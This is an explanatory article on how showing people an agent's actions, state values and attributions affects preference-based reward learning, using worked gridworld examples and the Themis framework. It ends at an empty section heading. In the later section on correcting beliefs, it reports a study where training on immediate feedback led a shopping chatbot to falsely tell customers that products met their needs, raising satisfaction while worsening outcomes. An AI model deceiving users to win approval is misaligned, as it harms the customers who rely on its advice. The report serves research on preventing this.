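# Showing people an agent's actions and state values when asking for their preferences

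## Preference queries, state values and what an agent can explain

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a numerical score called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Someone has to supply the rule for calculating these scores, which is called the reward function. In an arcade game, the rule can use the points on the screen. The rule is much harder to write for a care robot or a self-driving car, as Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, and an agent trained on a badly written rule can score well while behaving in ways nobody wanted.

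A preference query shows a person two clips of an agent's behaviour and asks which is better. Normally the person sees only the clips. Some researchers now add an explanation of why the agent moved as it did, how good it estimates its situation to be, or what the learning system is still uncertain about. Whether the explanation helps depends on how the person's answer is then used.

### The learning loop

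Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training loop that later systems still use. It maintains two neural networks. One is the policy, the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The other is the reward model, an estimate of the reward function behind the person's judgements. The loop runs as follows:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
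2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person.
3. The person picks one clip, calls the two equally good, or declines to compare them. The system discards the pair in the last case.
4. The system refits the reward model to all the answers so far, and the agent goes back to training on the new estimate.

In those experiments, each clip lasted one to two seconds. The contractors who did most of the judging read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, typically answered a query in three to five seconds, and saw less than 1% of what the agent did. The reward model's predictions replaced their judgement for the rest, so an odd answer affects how the agent is rewarded well beyond the clips that prompted it.

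In a small invented task, an agent stands in a corridor one cell wide, with the goal five moves to its right. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 50 and ends the attempt. The next three cells to the left each hold a coin that gives a reward of 1 and can be collected once. These reward values match those of a delivery game that Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) gave to human participants in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Two clips each show three moves from the starting cell. In the left clip, the agent collects all three coins, so its rewards sum to 3 − 3 = 0. In the right clip, it moves towards the goal and stops two cells short, so its rewards sum to −3. These sums are the clips' partial returns, which exclude any rewards after the clip ends.

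To learn from the person's choice, the system needs a preference model, an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B as

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two partial returns under the current reward model. Only the difference matters. Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and the left clip's lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a gap in points likewise predicts who will win.

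Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives high probability to the answers that people gave. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to it. If the person picks the left clip, the penalty is about 0.05 and the model changes little, but if they pick the right clip, the penalty is about 3.05 and the model has to change more. Both clips contain three moves, so the reward deducted for moving cancels out. Fitting to a vote for the right clip will therefore lower the reward for coins, unless the model can instead give credit for cells nearer the goal. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which stops a single slip from counting as overwhelming evidence.

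Someone might well prefer the right-hand clip because the agent is about to reach the goal. A Bradley-Terry model that compares clips by their summed rewards can't account for that reason. Other preference models can, such as those based on regret, which measures how much worse a clip's decisions were than the best ones available.

### State values and action values

What the right clip has going for it is its future, and reinforcement learning already has a quantity for that. The state value, written V, is the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. The action value, Q, is the same total when the agent first takes a particular action and follows the policy from then on. In the notation of Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, for tasks that end and that count later rewards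 at full weight,

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,s')+V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the present state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the state that follows.

At the start of the corridor, the best policy walks straight to the goal. It makes five moves at −1 each and then receives 50, so V is 45. The action value Q of a step to the right is also 45, which is −1 for the step plus 46 for the next position. For a step to the left, the coin's +1 cancels the −1 for the move, but the agent is then six moves from the goal, so Q is 44. Going on to collect the second and third coins lowers the total to 43 and then 42, because each coin cancels the move out to it but not the extra move back.

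Those figures are for the best policy. An agent that always collects the three coins before turning round has a starting value of 42, because V depends on what this agent will go on to do. The same cell can therefore correctly show 42 for one agent and 45 for another, and a viewer who doesn't know which policy the value is for can't tell whether a low value is due to the position or the policy.

In practice the number is an estimate from the critic, the part of a learning agent that predicts values, and critics make errors of their own. *Themis* (Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos, 2026), a software framework that combines preference learning with explanations, trains two value functions to limit a tendency to overestimate. A larger worry when showing values to the person answering the queries is that the critic adds up rewards from the reward model, which has learned only from that person's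 earlier answers (and perhaps other people's). Suppose the reward model wrongly assigns 3 to each coin. Collecting all three before heading for the goal now totals 48, against 45 for the direct walk, and the display will show the detour as better with as much apparent precision as before.

Comparisons between clips of equal length also determine only differences in reward. Adding 1 to the reward for every step in the corridor raises both sums in a three-move query by 3, so the predicted choice stays the same. But the state values change because moving is now free. The direct walk is worth 50, and the agent does best by gathering every coin first, for 53. Christiano and colleagues shifted predicted rewards to an average of zero, which is a reasonable convention but carries no information about what people want. Knox and colleagues prove a more general result: where trajectories can differ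 in length, even unlimited preferences based on partial return may not identify a reward function with the correct optimal policies. A displayed value may therefore depend partly on a zero point that isn't based on any human judgement.

### What an explanation can be about

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by what each method explains and how. For preference queries, three things matter to explain: the action the agent chose, the value it estimated, and the reason for asking this question.

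An explanation of the action is about the policy. In the corridor, it might highlight the goal marker as the part of the scene that contributed most to the step right. This highlighting is an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output. It can be entirely faithful to the policy without showing whether going right was a good idea.

An explanation of the value gives the critic's estimate or what produced it, such as "45 for right, 44 for left" or a map that colours each cell by its V. If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q, this also explains the action. But many agents choose actions with a separate network, in which case the critic's estimate is an assessment of the move, not its direct cause. Chouliaras and colleagues therefore let researchers apply attribution to either network. They also use the rewards and summaries of the whole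 policy as sources of explanation.

None of those sources covers the remaining thing to explain, which is why the system picked this pair of clips. The reason usually lies in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors on different samples of the answers and chose the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. This method is crude, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Suppose one predictor counts a corridor coin as worth 1 and another counts it as worth −1. The first gives the left clip a 95% chance of winning and the second gives it 5%, so the pair is a promising one to ask about. An honest explanation would be that the system hasn't learned what coins are worth. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) put a message of this kind in front of their queries, naming the feature that a robot's earlier lessons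 had left unclear and asking people to attend to it. Such a message can leave out the agent's own verdict, which the other two kinds of explanation can hardly avoid hinting at.

All of these explanations go from the system to the person. A separate line of research has people explain their choices to the agent, and the two are easy to confuse because both are called explanation. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) proposes an interface in which a person picks a clip and marks the time steps that decided their choice. The software works out which steps most affected the reward model's prediction, compares them with the person's marks, and adds a penalty where the two disagree. In the experiments, a program supplied all the answers and marks. Learning was faster in some simulated robot tasks, but when the answers had no errors, the advantage was conclusive in only one of three.

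Kaufmann and colleagues discuss annotations like these as an extension of the comparison query. Chouliaras and colleagues describe EXPAND, an earlier system in which people highlight parts of an image for the agent, as doing the opposite of what Themis does. When a person's explanation speeds up learning, the gain comes from extra information about the person, so that result can't show how reading something from the agent affects a person's judgement.

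### Four outcomes that are easy to run together

Studies of explanations report that they "help", and the word can refer to at least four measurements.

The most familiar aim of explanation is to help people understand the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) scored participants' written accounts of how an agent worked and tested whether they could predict its next action. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar test, in which participants predict the agent's path, and also asks them to rate how understandable, satisfying and trustworthy the explanations seem. These measures are sensible for people who will supervise a finished agent, but someone answering a preference query has a different task. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* treats agent development, learning, evaluation and deployment as phases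 with different explanation requirements. A preference query belongs to the learning phase because the person's answer changes the agent.

Another measure is agreement, or whether the person sides with the agent's choice or estimate. More agreement might mean that the agent was right and the explanation made this clear. It might also come from acquiescence, the general tendency of respondents to say yes. Kaufmann and colleagues list acquiescence among the biases that a labelling task can encourage, but they found no study that had measured such biases in this kind of training. Anchoring, a pull towards a figure seen beforehand, would look the same in the data.

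Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues test whether people answer as the algorithm assumes. They teach participants a reward function, collect their preferences, and calculate how probable those answers are under a chosen preference model. If an intervention makes the answers more probable, people are conforming to the model better, and the algorithm should interpret their answers more accurately.

The last requirement, that people report their own preferences accurately, is the purpose of the whole exercise and the hardest to check, because nobody can look up a person's true reward function. Researchers get round this by assigning one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the scores, and Merker and colleagues told theirs the four objectives of a coffee-carrying task. Both could then measure how well the system recovered the assigned goal. Whether people would convey their own wishes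 equally well is a separate question, and the ratings in Merker and colleagues' study give some reason to keep it open. Explanations improved recovery of the assigned reward, and participants found the queries easier and their purpose clearer, but their ratings of how well they could express what the robot needed to learn did not rise significantly. With 12 participants, that is weak evidence either way.

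In the corridor example, one explanation can raise some of these outcomes and lower others. Take a person who values each coin at 3. For her, the left clip sums to 6 and the right clip to −3, so she would choose left. The reward model still has coins at 1, so the screen shows "right 45, left 44". She now knows what the agent will do and would pass a prediction test. Suppose she also assumes that the figures reflect something she has missed, and chooses the right clip. She understands the agent better and agrees with it more, but her answer no longer reports her preference. It also no longer fits the algorithm's assumption, because Bradley-Terry with her real rewards gives the left clip more than a 99.9% chance. The next refit will push the coin reward down further, when it was already too low.

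Showing partial returns can have a different effect. Suppose this time that the person's values match the corridor's rewards exactly, and he likes the right clip because the agent is nearly at the goal. If the screen shows the partial returns, 0 for left and −3 for right, he may switch to left. He would then disagree with an agent that goes right, and he would have given up his own judgement of which behaviour was better. But left is the more useful answer for an algorithm that reads every choice as a comparison of sums, because it correctly implies that coins are worth something. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend such interventions on the ground that they change how people express a preference without changing the underlying reward function. That defence works if the displayed sums are right. They were right in the experiment because the software calculated them from the true reward function,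 which a system that is still learning from people does not have.

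## The values people already use when they compare clips

Someone watching an unfinished clip usually has some idea of what will happen next. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a fast-moving car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall when the clip stops. In the other, the car narrowly avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape reduces the reward within its clip, so the clip that stops before the crash has the higher partial return. Most people would presumably still prefer the clip with the scrape, because they can see that the other car is about to crash. In effect, they have estimated the value of that clip's last frame. If the screen also shows the critic's value for that frame, they have two estimates of the same future and may keep their own, adopt the critic's, or mix the two.

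### Scoring a clip that stops early

Preference models differ in how much of this foresight they attribute to people. For a clip of $n$ moves that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$, with $V^*$ and $Q^*$ standing for values under the best policy, three quantities can summarise how good the clip is:

$$\text{partial return}=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

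$$\text{change in expected return}=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t+V^*(s_n)-V^*(s_0)$$

Regret adds up how much worse each move in a clip was than the best move available. Change in expected return is the reward the agent collected during the clip plus its expected return afterwards, minus its expected return before the clip. Either can replace partial return in the Bradley-Terry formula, with the sign of regret reversed because less regret is better.

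In the corridor, clip A is the earlier right-hand clip, where the agent heads for the goal, and clip B is the left-hand clip, where it takes the three coins.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | 0 |
| Value of the starting state | 45 | 45 |
| Value of the end state | 48 | 42 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −3 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |

Clip B ends eight moves from the goal with no coins left, so its final state has a value of 42. Each of its three steps was worth 1 less than a step to the right. Using the same rewards, the partial return model predicts a 95% chance that people prefer B, while the regret model predicts a 95% chance that they prefer A.

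When every move has a certain result, as here, change in expected return is just regret with the sign flipped, but the two differ when results depend on chance. Knox and colleagues consider a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of losing 10 or winning some other amount. If the win is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is the better decision. When the agent gambles and loses, its regret is 0 because the decision was right, but its change in expected return is −10.5. If people compare a clip of that loss with a clip of the safe action, the regret model predicts a 62% chance that they prefer the loss, while the model based on change in expected return predicts almost none. Displaying the action value before the move therefore invites people to judge the decision, while displaying the state value after the move invites them to judge the outcome.

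Both quantities also require the viewer to work out how the best policy would continue. *SP3O* (2026) relaxes this requirement by basing its preference model on the action value of the policy under evaluation, so the viewer only has to learn from the clips how this agent behaves and predict how it would continue.

### What people chose in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid to find out which formula best describes people. A van drives to a destination. Moves, coins and the goal have the same rewards as in the corridor, but a move on brick subtracts 2, a roadblock subtracts another 1, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50 and ends the game. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, learned these amounts as dollars and practised driving the van. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, with no values or totals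 on the screen.

Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did too badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep at least once. This left 50 people and 1,812 preferences, so the results describe people who had understood the game. The researchers also deliberately chose many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, which probably makes the contrast between the models sharper than it would be for clips picked at random.

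Expected future outcomes affected people's choices. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the clip whose state value had improved more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in the two groups of pairs that were large enough to test.

Regret also predicted the answers better. Its average penalty per answer was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. The partial return model typically assigned a probability of about 54% to the answer a person chose, and the regret model about 56%. The improvement is real, but neither model could predict individual answers with much confidence.

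A more flexible model, which fitted a separate weight to each component, reached 0.55. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the end state's value had a weight of 0.94 and the starting state's value had a weight of −0.53. Those two weights would both be 0 in a pure partial return model, and 1 and −1 in a pure regret model. These participants gave the end state's value nearly as much weight as the rewards they had watched, although nobody had shown them any state values. They gave the starting state's value about half the weight that regret requires, which makes no difference when both clips start in the same state. In the corridor example, the fitted weights give clip A about a 71% chance of being preferred, compared with 5% under partial return.

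Regret, the better description of people's answers, also helped with learning. Knox and colleagues fitted reward functions to the answers under each model, computed the best policy for each reward function, and scored that policy using the rewards they had taught participants. With about 180 answers or more, both models produced near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often, but the difference in average score was not statistically significant for the smallest sets.

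The gap was much larger with only the first 1,437 answers. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, those answers gave a score of 0.999 with regret and −12.7 with partial return. In those pairs, both clips always contained the same number of moves before the game ended, so the partial return model had no zero point for reward and couldn't determine whether an extra move adds or subtracts reward. The researchers then collected pairs in which some clips end early, specifically to help the partial return model, and its score recovered. The modest gap on the full data is a fairer estimate of what an algorithm gains by allowing for foresight.

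Regret has drawbacks too. It depends on the best policy, which changes whenever the reward estimate changes, so the researchers had to approximate regret using a set of policies they had computed in advance. A regret model also does badly when people don't use foresight. In simulations on 100 small delivery maps, fitting a regret model to answers based on partial return worked worse than fitting a partial return model to answers based on regret.

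### When a wrong belief looks like a different goal

The regret model assumes that people know how the world works and what the best policy would do in it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop that assumption. They score a clip by its bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t+V(s_n)$$

Here $V$ is the future reward the person expects from the last state, whether or not that expectation is right. Their example is a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. A person who thinks the grid has walls wants the robot to head straight for the treasure. Another person with the same goal may want it to go the other way, because they think a robot that leaves on the left reappears on the right.

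The corridor example shows how an algorithm might interpret such an answer. Suppose a woman's goals match the corridor's rewards exactly, but she believes that a hidden passage leads from the last coin to the goal in one move. She therefore values the end of clip B at 49 instead of 42. Clip B now totals 49 and clip A totals 45, so she picks B with a probability of 98%. A regret-based algorithm that knows there is no passage has to attribute her choice to her rewards. If only the coin's reward can change, the best fit is about 3.3 per coin. This treats her false belief as a preference for coins, and an agent trained on that figure will make the detour every time.

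Marklund and Van Roy prove that answers to preference queries can, in principle, separate what a person wants from what they expect to happen after a clip. The theorem requires that a reward function can express the person's preferences between complete futures. It also requires that the person compares clips by comparing the futures they imagine following them, using one consistent picture of how the agent and the world will carry on. In that picture, the clip can't affect how the agent spends its time in the very long run. Under these conditions, some reward function and value function together reproduce all of the person's preferences between clips, and the reward function in any such pair ranks complete futures as the person would. The imagined future doesn't have to be accurate. Roughly, the person's belief about what follows a clip's last state adds the same amount to every clip that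 ends there, so any preference among those clips must come from the rewards along the way.

The same paper analyzes what happens when the algorithm's assumption about how people choose is wrong. The table shows whether an algorithm that knows how the world works could recover a person's goals from unlimited answers.

| How the person chooses | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
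|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

The "yes" for a partial return algorithm and a person who chooses by regret may seem odd. In that case, the algorithm learns each move's advantage, which is its regret with the sign flipped, and treats it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) had already examined the consequences of that confusion. In the corridor, a step right would earn 0 and a step left −1, and the agent would still walk to the goal. Marklund and Van Roy prove that such rewards rank policies in the same order as the original rewards, as long as the person's beliefs match the environment the agent works in.

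A partial return algorithm is more likely to go wrong when people compare clips by bootstrapped return, even if their state values are accurate. Suppose one move earns 0 and another earns 0.5, but the query shows the worse move leading to a state worth 1 and the better move leading to a state worth −1. The person will sensibly prefer the clip with the worse move. If enough queries look like this, the algorithm will assign that move the higher reward.

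The theorem doesn't limit how many answers the separation takes. Marklund and Van Roy tested this only in simulation, using a five-by-five grid and two artificial people who both wanted the robot in the top right corner. One of them believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the shared goal from either person's answers about three-step clips. However, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. That is more than eight times the number of answers in the delivery study, for a grid with a quarter as many cells. The algorithm learned a separate number for every cell, so one that can generalise might need far fewer comparisons.

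They then multiplied one artificial person's values by 2, 4 and 8, and learning slowed markedly, because large expectations about the future obscure small differences in reward. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same state, because identical end values cancel, and the benefit was greatest where the values were largest. Displaying the end values in such a query wouldn't help the person choose, since both clips would show the same one. So showing end values is pointless in the queries from which an algorithm learns rewards most efficiently. These artificial people followed the bootstrapped return formula, with exactly the kind of random variation the algorithm assumed. Real people's expectations may be much less consistent.

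### Whether an accurate value would correct the belief

The woman in the corridor seems to need the correct figure. If she saw that the end of clip B is worth 42, she would presumably give up on the passage and choose A.

But 42 combines a fact, that the goal is eight moves away, with a judgement, that reaching it is worth 50 and each move subtracts 1. The woman in the earlier example who values each coin at 3 already knows the corridor and prefers B. If she defers to the same figure, she will switch to A too, and the algorithm will receive the same answer from both women. A displayed value can safely correct a person's belief only if it was calculated from that person's own goals, which the query is meant to discover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could meet this condition when they displayed regret because they had assigned the goals themselves.

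A display could instead show the forecast and let the person judge its value, for example by playing the rest of clip B as the agent walks all the way back. The woman who believed in the passage would see her mistake, and the one who likes coins could still choose B. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with chatbots that advise shoppers. When evaluators gave feedback straight after the conversation, training led a chatbot to claim falsely that products had the 8K resolution a customer needed. Satisfaction ratings rose while customers' results got worse. When evaluators first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, training improved those results. The simulation didn't depend on the chatbot's advice, so the chatbot couldn't gain by predicting a good outcome. A language model replaced the human judges during training, but Liang and colleagues also report better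 outcomes and higher satisfaction in an online study with people.

Another option is to leave people's beliefs about the agent's behaviour as they are and account for them when interpreting the feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes estimating what a person thinks the agent did and treating their feedback as a judgment of that imagined behaviour. The work is theoretical, and since nobody can model a person's beliefs exactly, it looks for less exact models that would still be good enough.

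Even a value based on the right goals helps only if the person uses it as a forecast, in place of their own estimate of what comes after the clip. The delivery participants were already giving the end state almost full weight. Someone who adds the displayed value to their own estimate will count the future twice. Suppose one clip earns 5 more than another but ends in a state worth 3 less. It is better by 2 overall, but double counting makes it look worse by 1. An algorithm that learns the person's values separately from their rewards could correct for this error, but it would learn more slowly, as Marklund and Van Roy saw when they doubled the values. It could not correct for a person who always picks the clip with the higher displayed value, because those answers contain no information about the rewards inside the clips.

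With a partial return algorithm, correcting the belief can make the reward estimate worse. The woman who believed in the passage chose B, which happened to match the algorithm's prediction. Once her belief is corrected, she chooses A, and the algorithm will change a reward estimate that was already correct.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a general version of this. Suppose people compare single moves from the same state by bootstrapped return, but the algorithm assumes they use partial return. With unlimited answers that link all the states, the learned reward is the person's value function plus a constant. In their three-state example, the agent must pass through a state with a reward of −1 to reach a large reward, and afterwards it spends a long time in a state with zero reward. An agent trained on the learned reward stays in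 the −1 state permanently, because that state has a high value and the agent can remain there. Its true average reward is therefore −1, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues designed the example to be sensitive to confusing value with reward, and they leave open how often real tasks share its structure. The person's values in the example are already accurate, so displaying correct values would not change them.

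## Themis: generating explanations before a person chooses

While a system is still learning, the only values it can show are estimates from a partly trained agent. It must present them in a form that a person can understand before answering. Chouliaras and colleagues built Themis for experiments in this setting because they knew of no public framework that combined preference learning with explanations.

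### The path of a query

Training begins without any human input. The agent explores for a while, earning reward for visiting varied states, so that the system has some diverse behaviour to ask about. It stores each move in a replay buffer, a large memory of past states, actions and rewards. The main loop then starts, and at regular intervals Themis runs a batch of queries:

1. It samples pairs of equally long clips from recent episodes in the replay buffer. In the published experiments, it chose pairs on which three reward estimators disagreed most.
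2. It generates explanations for the two clips.
3. It renders the clips as video. The stored states are usually in a form that people can't read, so Themis loads them into a copy of the game and redraws them. In a deterministic game, it can load the first state and replay the recorded actions.
4. An uploader sends the videos to cloud storage, and a researcher decides when participants can see them on a website.
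5. The participant watches the clips as often as they like and picks the left or the right one.
6. The researcher releases the answers, and Themis refits the reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry formula.
7. Themis replaces every reward in the replay buffer with the new model's estimate, and the agent goes back to training.

The relabelling in the last step comes from *PEBBLE* (2021), an earlier preference-learning algorithm that used it to learn more from an agent's old experience.

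The sample videos have four panels. The top two show the clips as a player would see them. The bottom two show the same clips at the low resolution that the agent's network receives, with a heat map overlaid. Participants see the clips and the explanation together and answer once, so it's impossible to tell from the answer what they would have chosen without the heat map.

### What Themis can explain

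Themis allows for explanations of single outputs, the whole policy and the reward. An attribution method explains either one action chosen by the actor network or one value estimated by the critic network. A policy summary uses the replay buffer and both networks. A reward explanation can use either the reward model or the environment's scoring rule.

Themis comes with only three ready-made methods, all from Captum, a software library for interpreting neural networks: Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP and TracInCP. The published settings have separate switches for explaining actions and state values, but none for policy summaries or rewards. Chouliaras and colleagues list explaining the reward model in more detail as future work.

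### Dividing a value among its inputs

Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP both divide a network's output among its inputs. Gradients measure how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that simply using gradients to divide the output can give no credit to an input that matters. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit even though the output depends on nothing else.

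Their method, Integrated Gradients, measures the gradient all the way from a neutral starting point, called the baseline, to the actual input:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image.
2. Move from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line, changing all the inputs together.
3. Measure the gradient for each input at many points along the line.
4. Average each input's gradients and multiply by how far that input moved.

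In symbols, for input $i$, with $x'$ as the baseline and $u$ as the fraction of the line covered so far,

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+u(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,du$$

A toy critic makes this concrete. It estimates a state's value from the agent's progress $x$ and the hazard $h$ near it:

$$V=10x-4h-2xh$$

The last term makes a hazard lower the value more when there is more progress to lose. With $x=3$ and $h=1$, the value is 30 − 4 − 6 = 20. The baseline has no progress and no hazard, so its value is 0. Along the line, progress is $3u$ and hazard is $u$. The gradient for progress is $10-2u$, which averages 9. Progress increased by 3, so its attribution is 9 × 3 = 27. The gradient for hazard is $-4-6u$, which averages −7. Hazard increased by 1, so its attribution is −7.

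The two attributions add up to 20, the whole difference between this state and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Multiplying the inputs by the gradients at the final state alone would give 24 and −10, which add up to only 14.

Kernel SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from the game theory of dividing a payout among players who earned it together. A Shapley value adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order. The toy critic has two orders:

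| Order | Progress adds | Hazard adds |
|---|---|---|
| Progress first | 30 | −10 |
| Hazard first | 24 | −4 |
| Average | 27 | −7 |

Twenty inputs can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use a regression instead of going through the orders. Kernel SHAP switches inputs on and off in various combinations, runs the model on each combination, and fits a simple sum of contributions to the results. Lundberg and Lee derived a way to weight the combinations so that the fitted contributions equal the Shapley values. In the toy critic, the four combinations give 0 with neither input, 30 with progress alone, −4 with hazard alone and 20 with both. The weights force the fit to match the first and last results exactly, so the contributions must add up to 20. The closest fit to the other two results is again 27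 for progress and −7 for hazard, which misses each result by 3.

A neural network usually can't leave an input blank, so Kernel SHAP has to fill in the inputs it switches off, typically by treating the inputs as independent. On a game screen, this can produce frames that could never occur in play. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar combinations distort Shapley-style attributions. They also point out that these methods need a lot of computation on images, since even a 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 inputs, whereas Integrated Gradients needs only 20 to 300 runs of the network. Grouping pixels into patches makes Kernel SHAP practical, but the choice of patches then affects what the viewer sees.

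The two methods agree on the toy critic because both split the last term's −6 equally, giving progress and hazard −3 each. They can disagree on other functions. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. Several proofs single out Integrated Gradients as the only method with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance. Two faithful explanations of the same critic can therefore differ without either being wrong.

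### What a viewer could learn from 27 and −7

Suppose a participant sees "value 20: progress +27, hazard −7" beside a clip. She can tell that this critic's value estimate for the state is above the baseline, that progress raised it, and that the hazard lowered it. If she had missed the hazard, she now knows to look for it.

She might also conclude that the state would be worth 7 more without the hazard, but the critic would raise its estimate by 10, to 30. The same display would come from a different critic, $V=9x-7h$, for which removing the hazard would add 7. The displays would match because the attributions split the interaction between progress and hazard across two totals.

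The figures also depend on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a slightly earlier state with the same hazard but progress of only 2. The critic's value for that state is 12, so the difference is 8. All of that difference is attributed to progress, and the figure for hazard is 0. A participant who doesn't know the baseline could take the 0 to mean that the hazard doesn't matter.

This problem is harder to notice in a heat map. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero. In the arcade game *Breakout*, the player knocks bricks out of a wall, and the gaps are black. The critic might rely heavily on a gap that the ball can escape through, but the map would leave it unmarked. If a map looks wrong, the viewer also can't tell whether the critic or the attribution method is at fault.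 Sundararajan and colleagues found these two sources of error hard to separate in their own evaluations, so they argued from formal properties instead.

None of this settles which clip is better. Suppose the other clip ends with progress of 2 and no hazard. The toy critic also values that state at 20 (+20 for progress, 0 for hazard), but a cautious person may strongly prefer the safe ending, and the query is meant to find that out. An explanation that draws her attention to the hazard but lets her decide how bad it is could make her answer more informative, whereas if she accepts 7 as the right penalty for the hazard, her answer only repeats the critic's estimate.

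### Tracing a prediction to earlier training data

TracInCP explains an output by identifying the training examples that influenced it. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from a single training step. When a network learns from one example, its weights move in the direction that reduces the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) on that example. This also changes the loss on every other example. If two examples pull the weights in similar directions, learning from one improves the prediction for the other.

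Adding up this effect over a whole training run would mean replaying every step. TracInCP uses checkpoints instead, which are copies of the network's weights saved along the way:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(w_i,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_i,z')$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the prediction to explain, $w_i$ is the weights at checkpoint $i$, $\eta_i$ is the training step size there, and $\ell$ is the loss. Examples with positive scores, called proponents, reduced the loss on the prediction, while those with negative scores, called opponents, increased it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

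A reward model's training examples are people's earlier answers. Suppose the model has a single adjustable number, the reward for a coin, currently set to 1. It predicts that people will prefer a clip with one coin to a clip with none. One earlier participant chose a clip with three coins over a clip with none, and another, shown the same pair, chose the clip with none. With one checkpoint and a step size of 0.1, the first answer scores about +0.004 and the second about −0.077. The second answer has about 20 times as much influence because the model considered it much less likely.

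An unusual answer can be a real preference or a mistake, and TracInCP is good at finding mistakes in ordinary labelled data. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and ranked every example by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for two other methods. A researcher running Themis could rank preference answers the same way to choose which ones to check.

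It's less clear what a participant should do with a list of influential answers. The list could show her that an estimate depends on a few earlier choices, which neither of the other methods can do. But it would also show her other people's votes just before she casts her own.

Applying TracInCP to the critic is more awkward because Garima and colleagues derived the method for training on fixed labels. The critic learns from rewards that Themis rewrites whenever the reward model changes, so its loss at an old checkpoint may depend on targets that no longer exist.

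### What the state value includes

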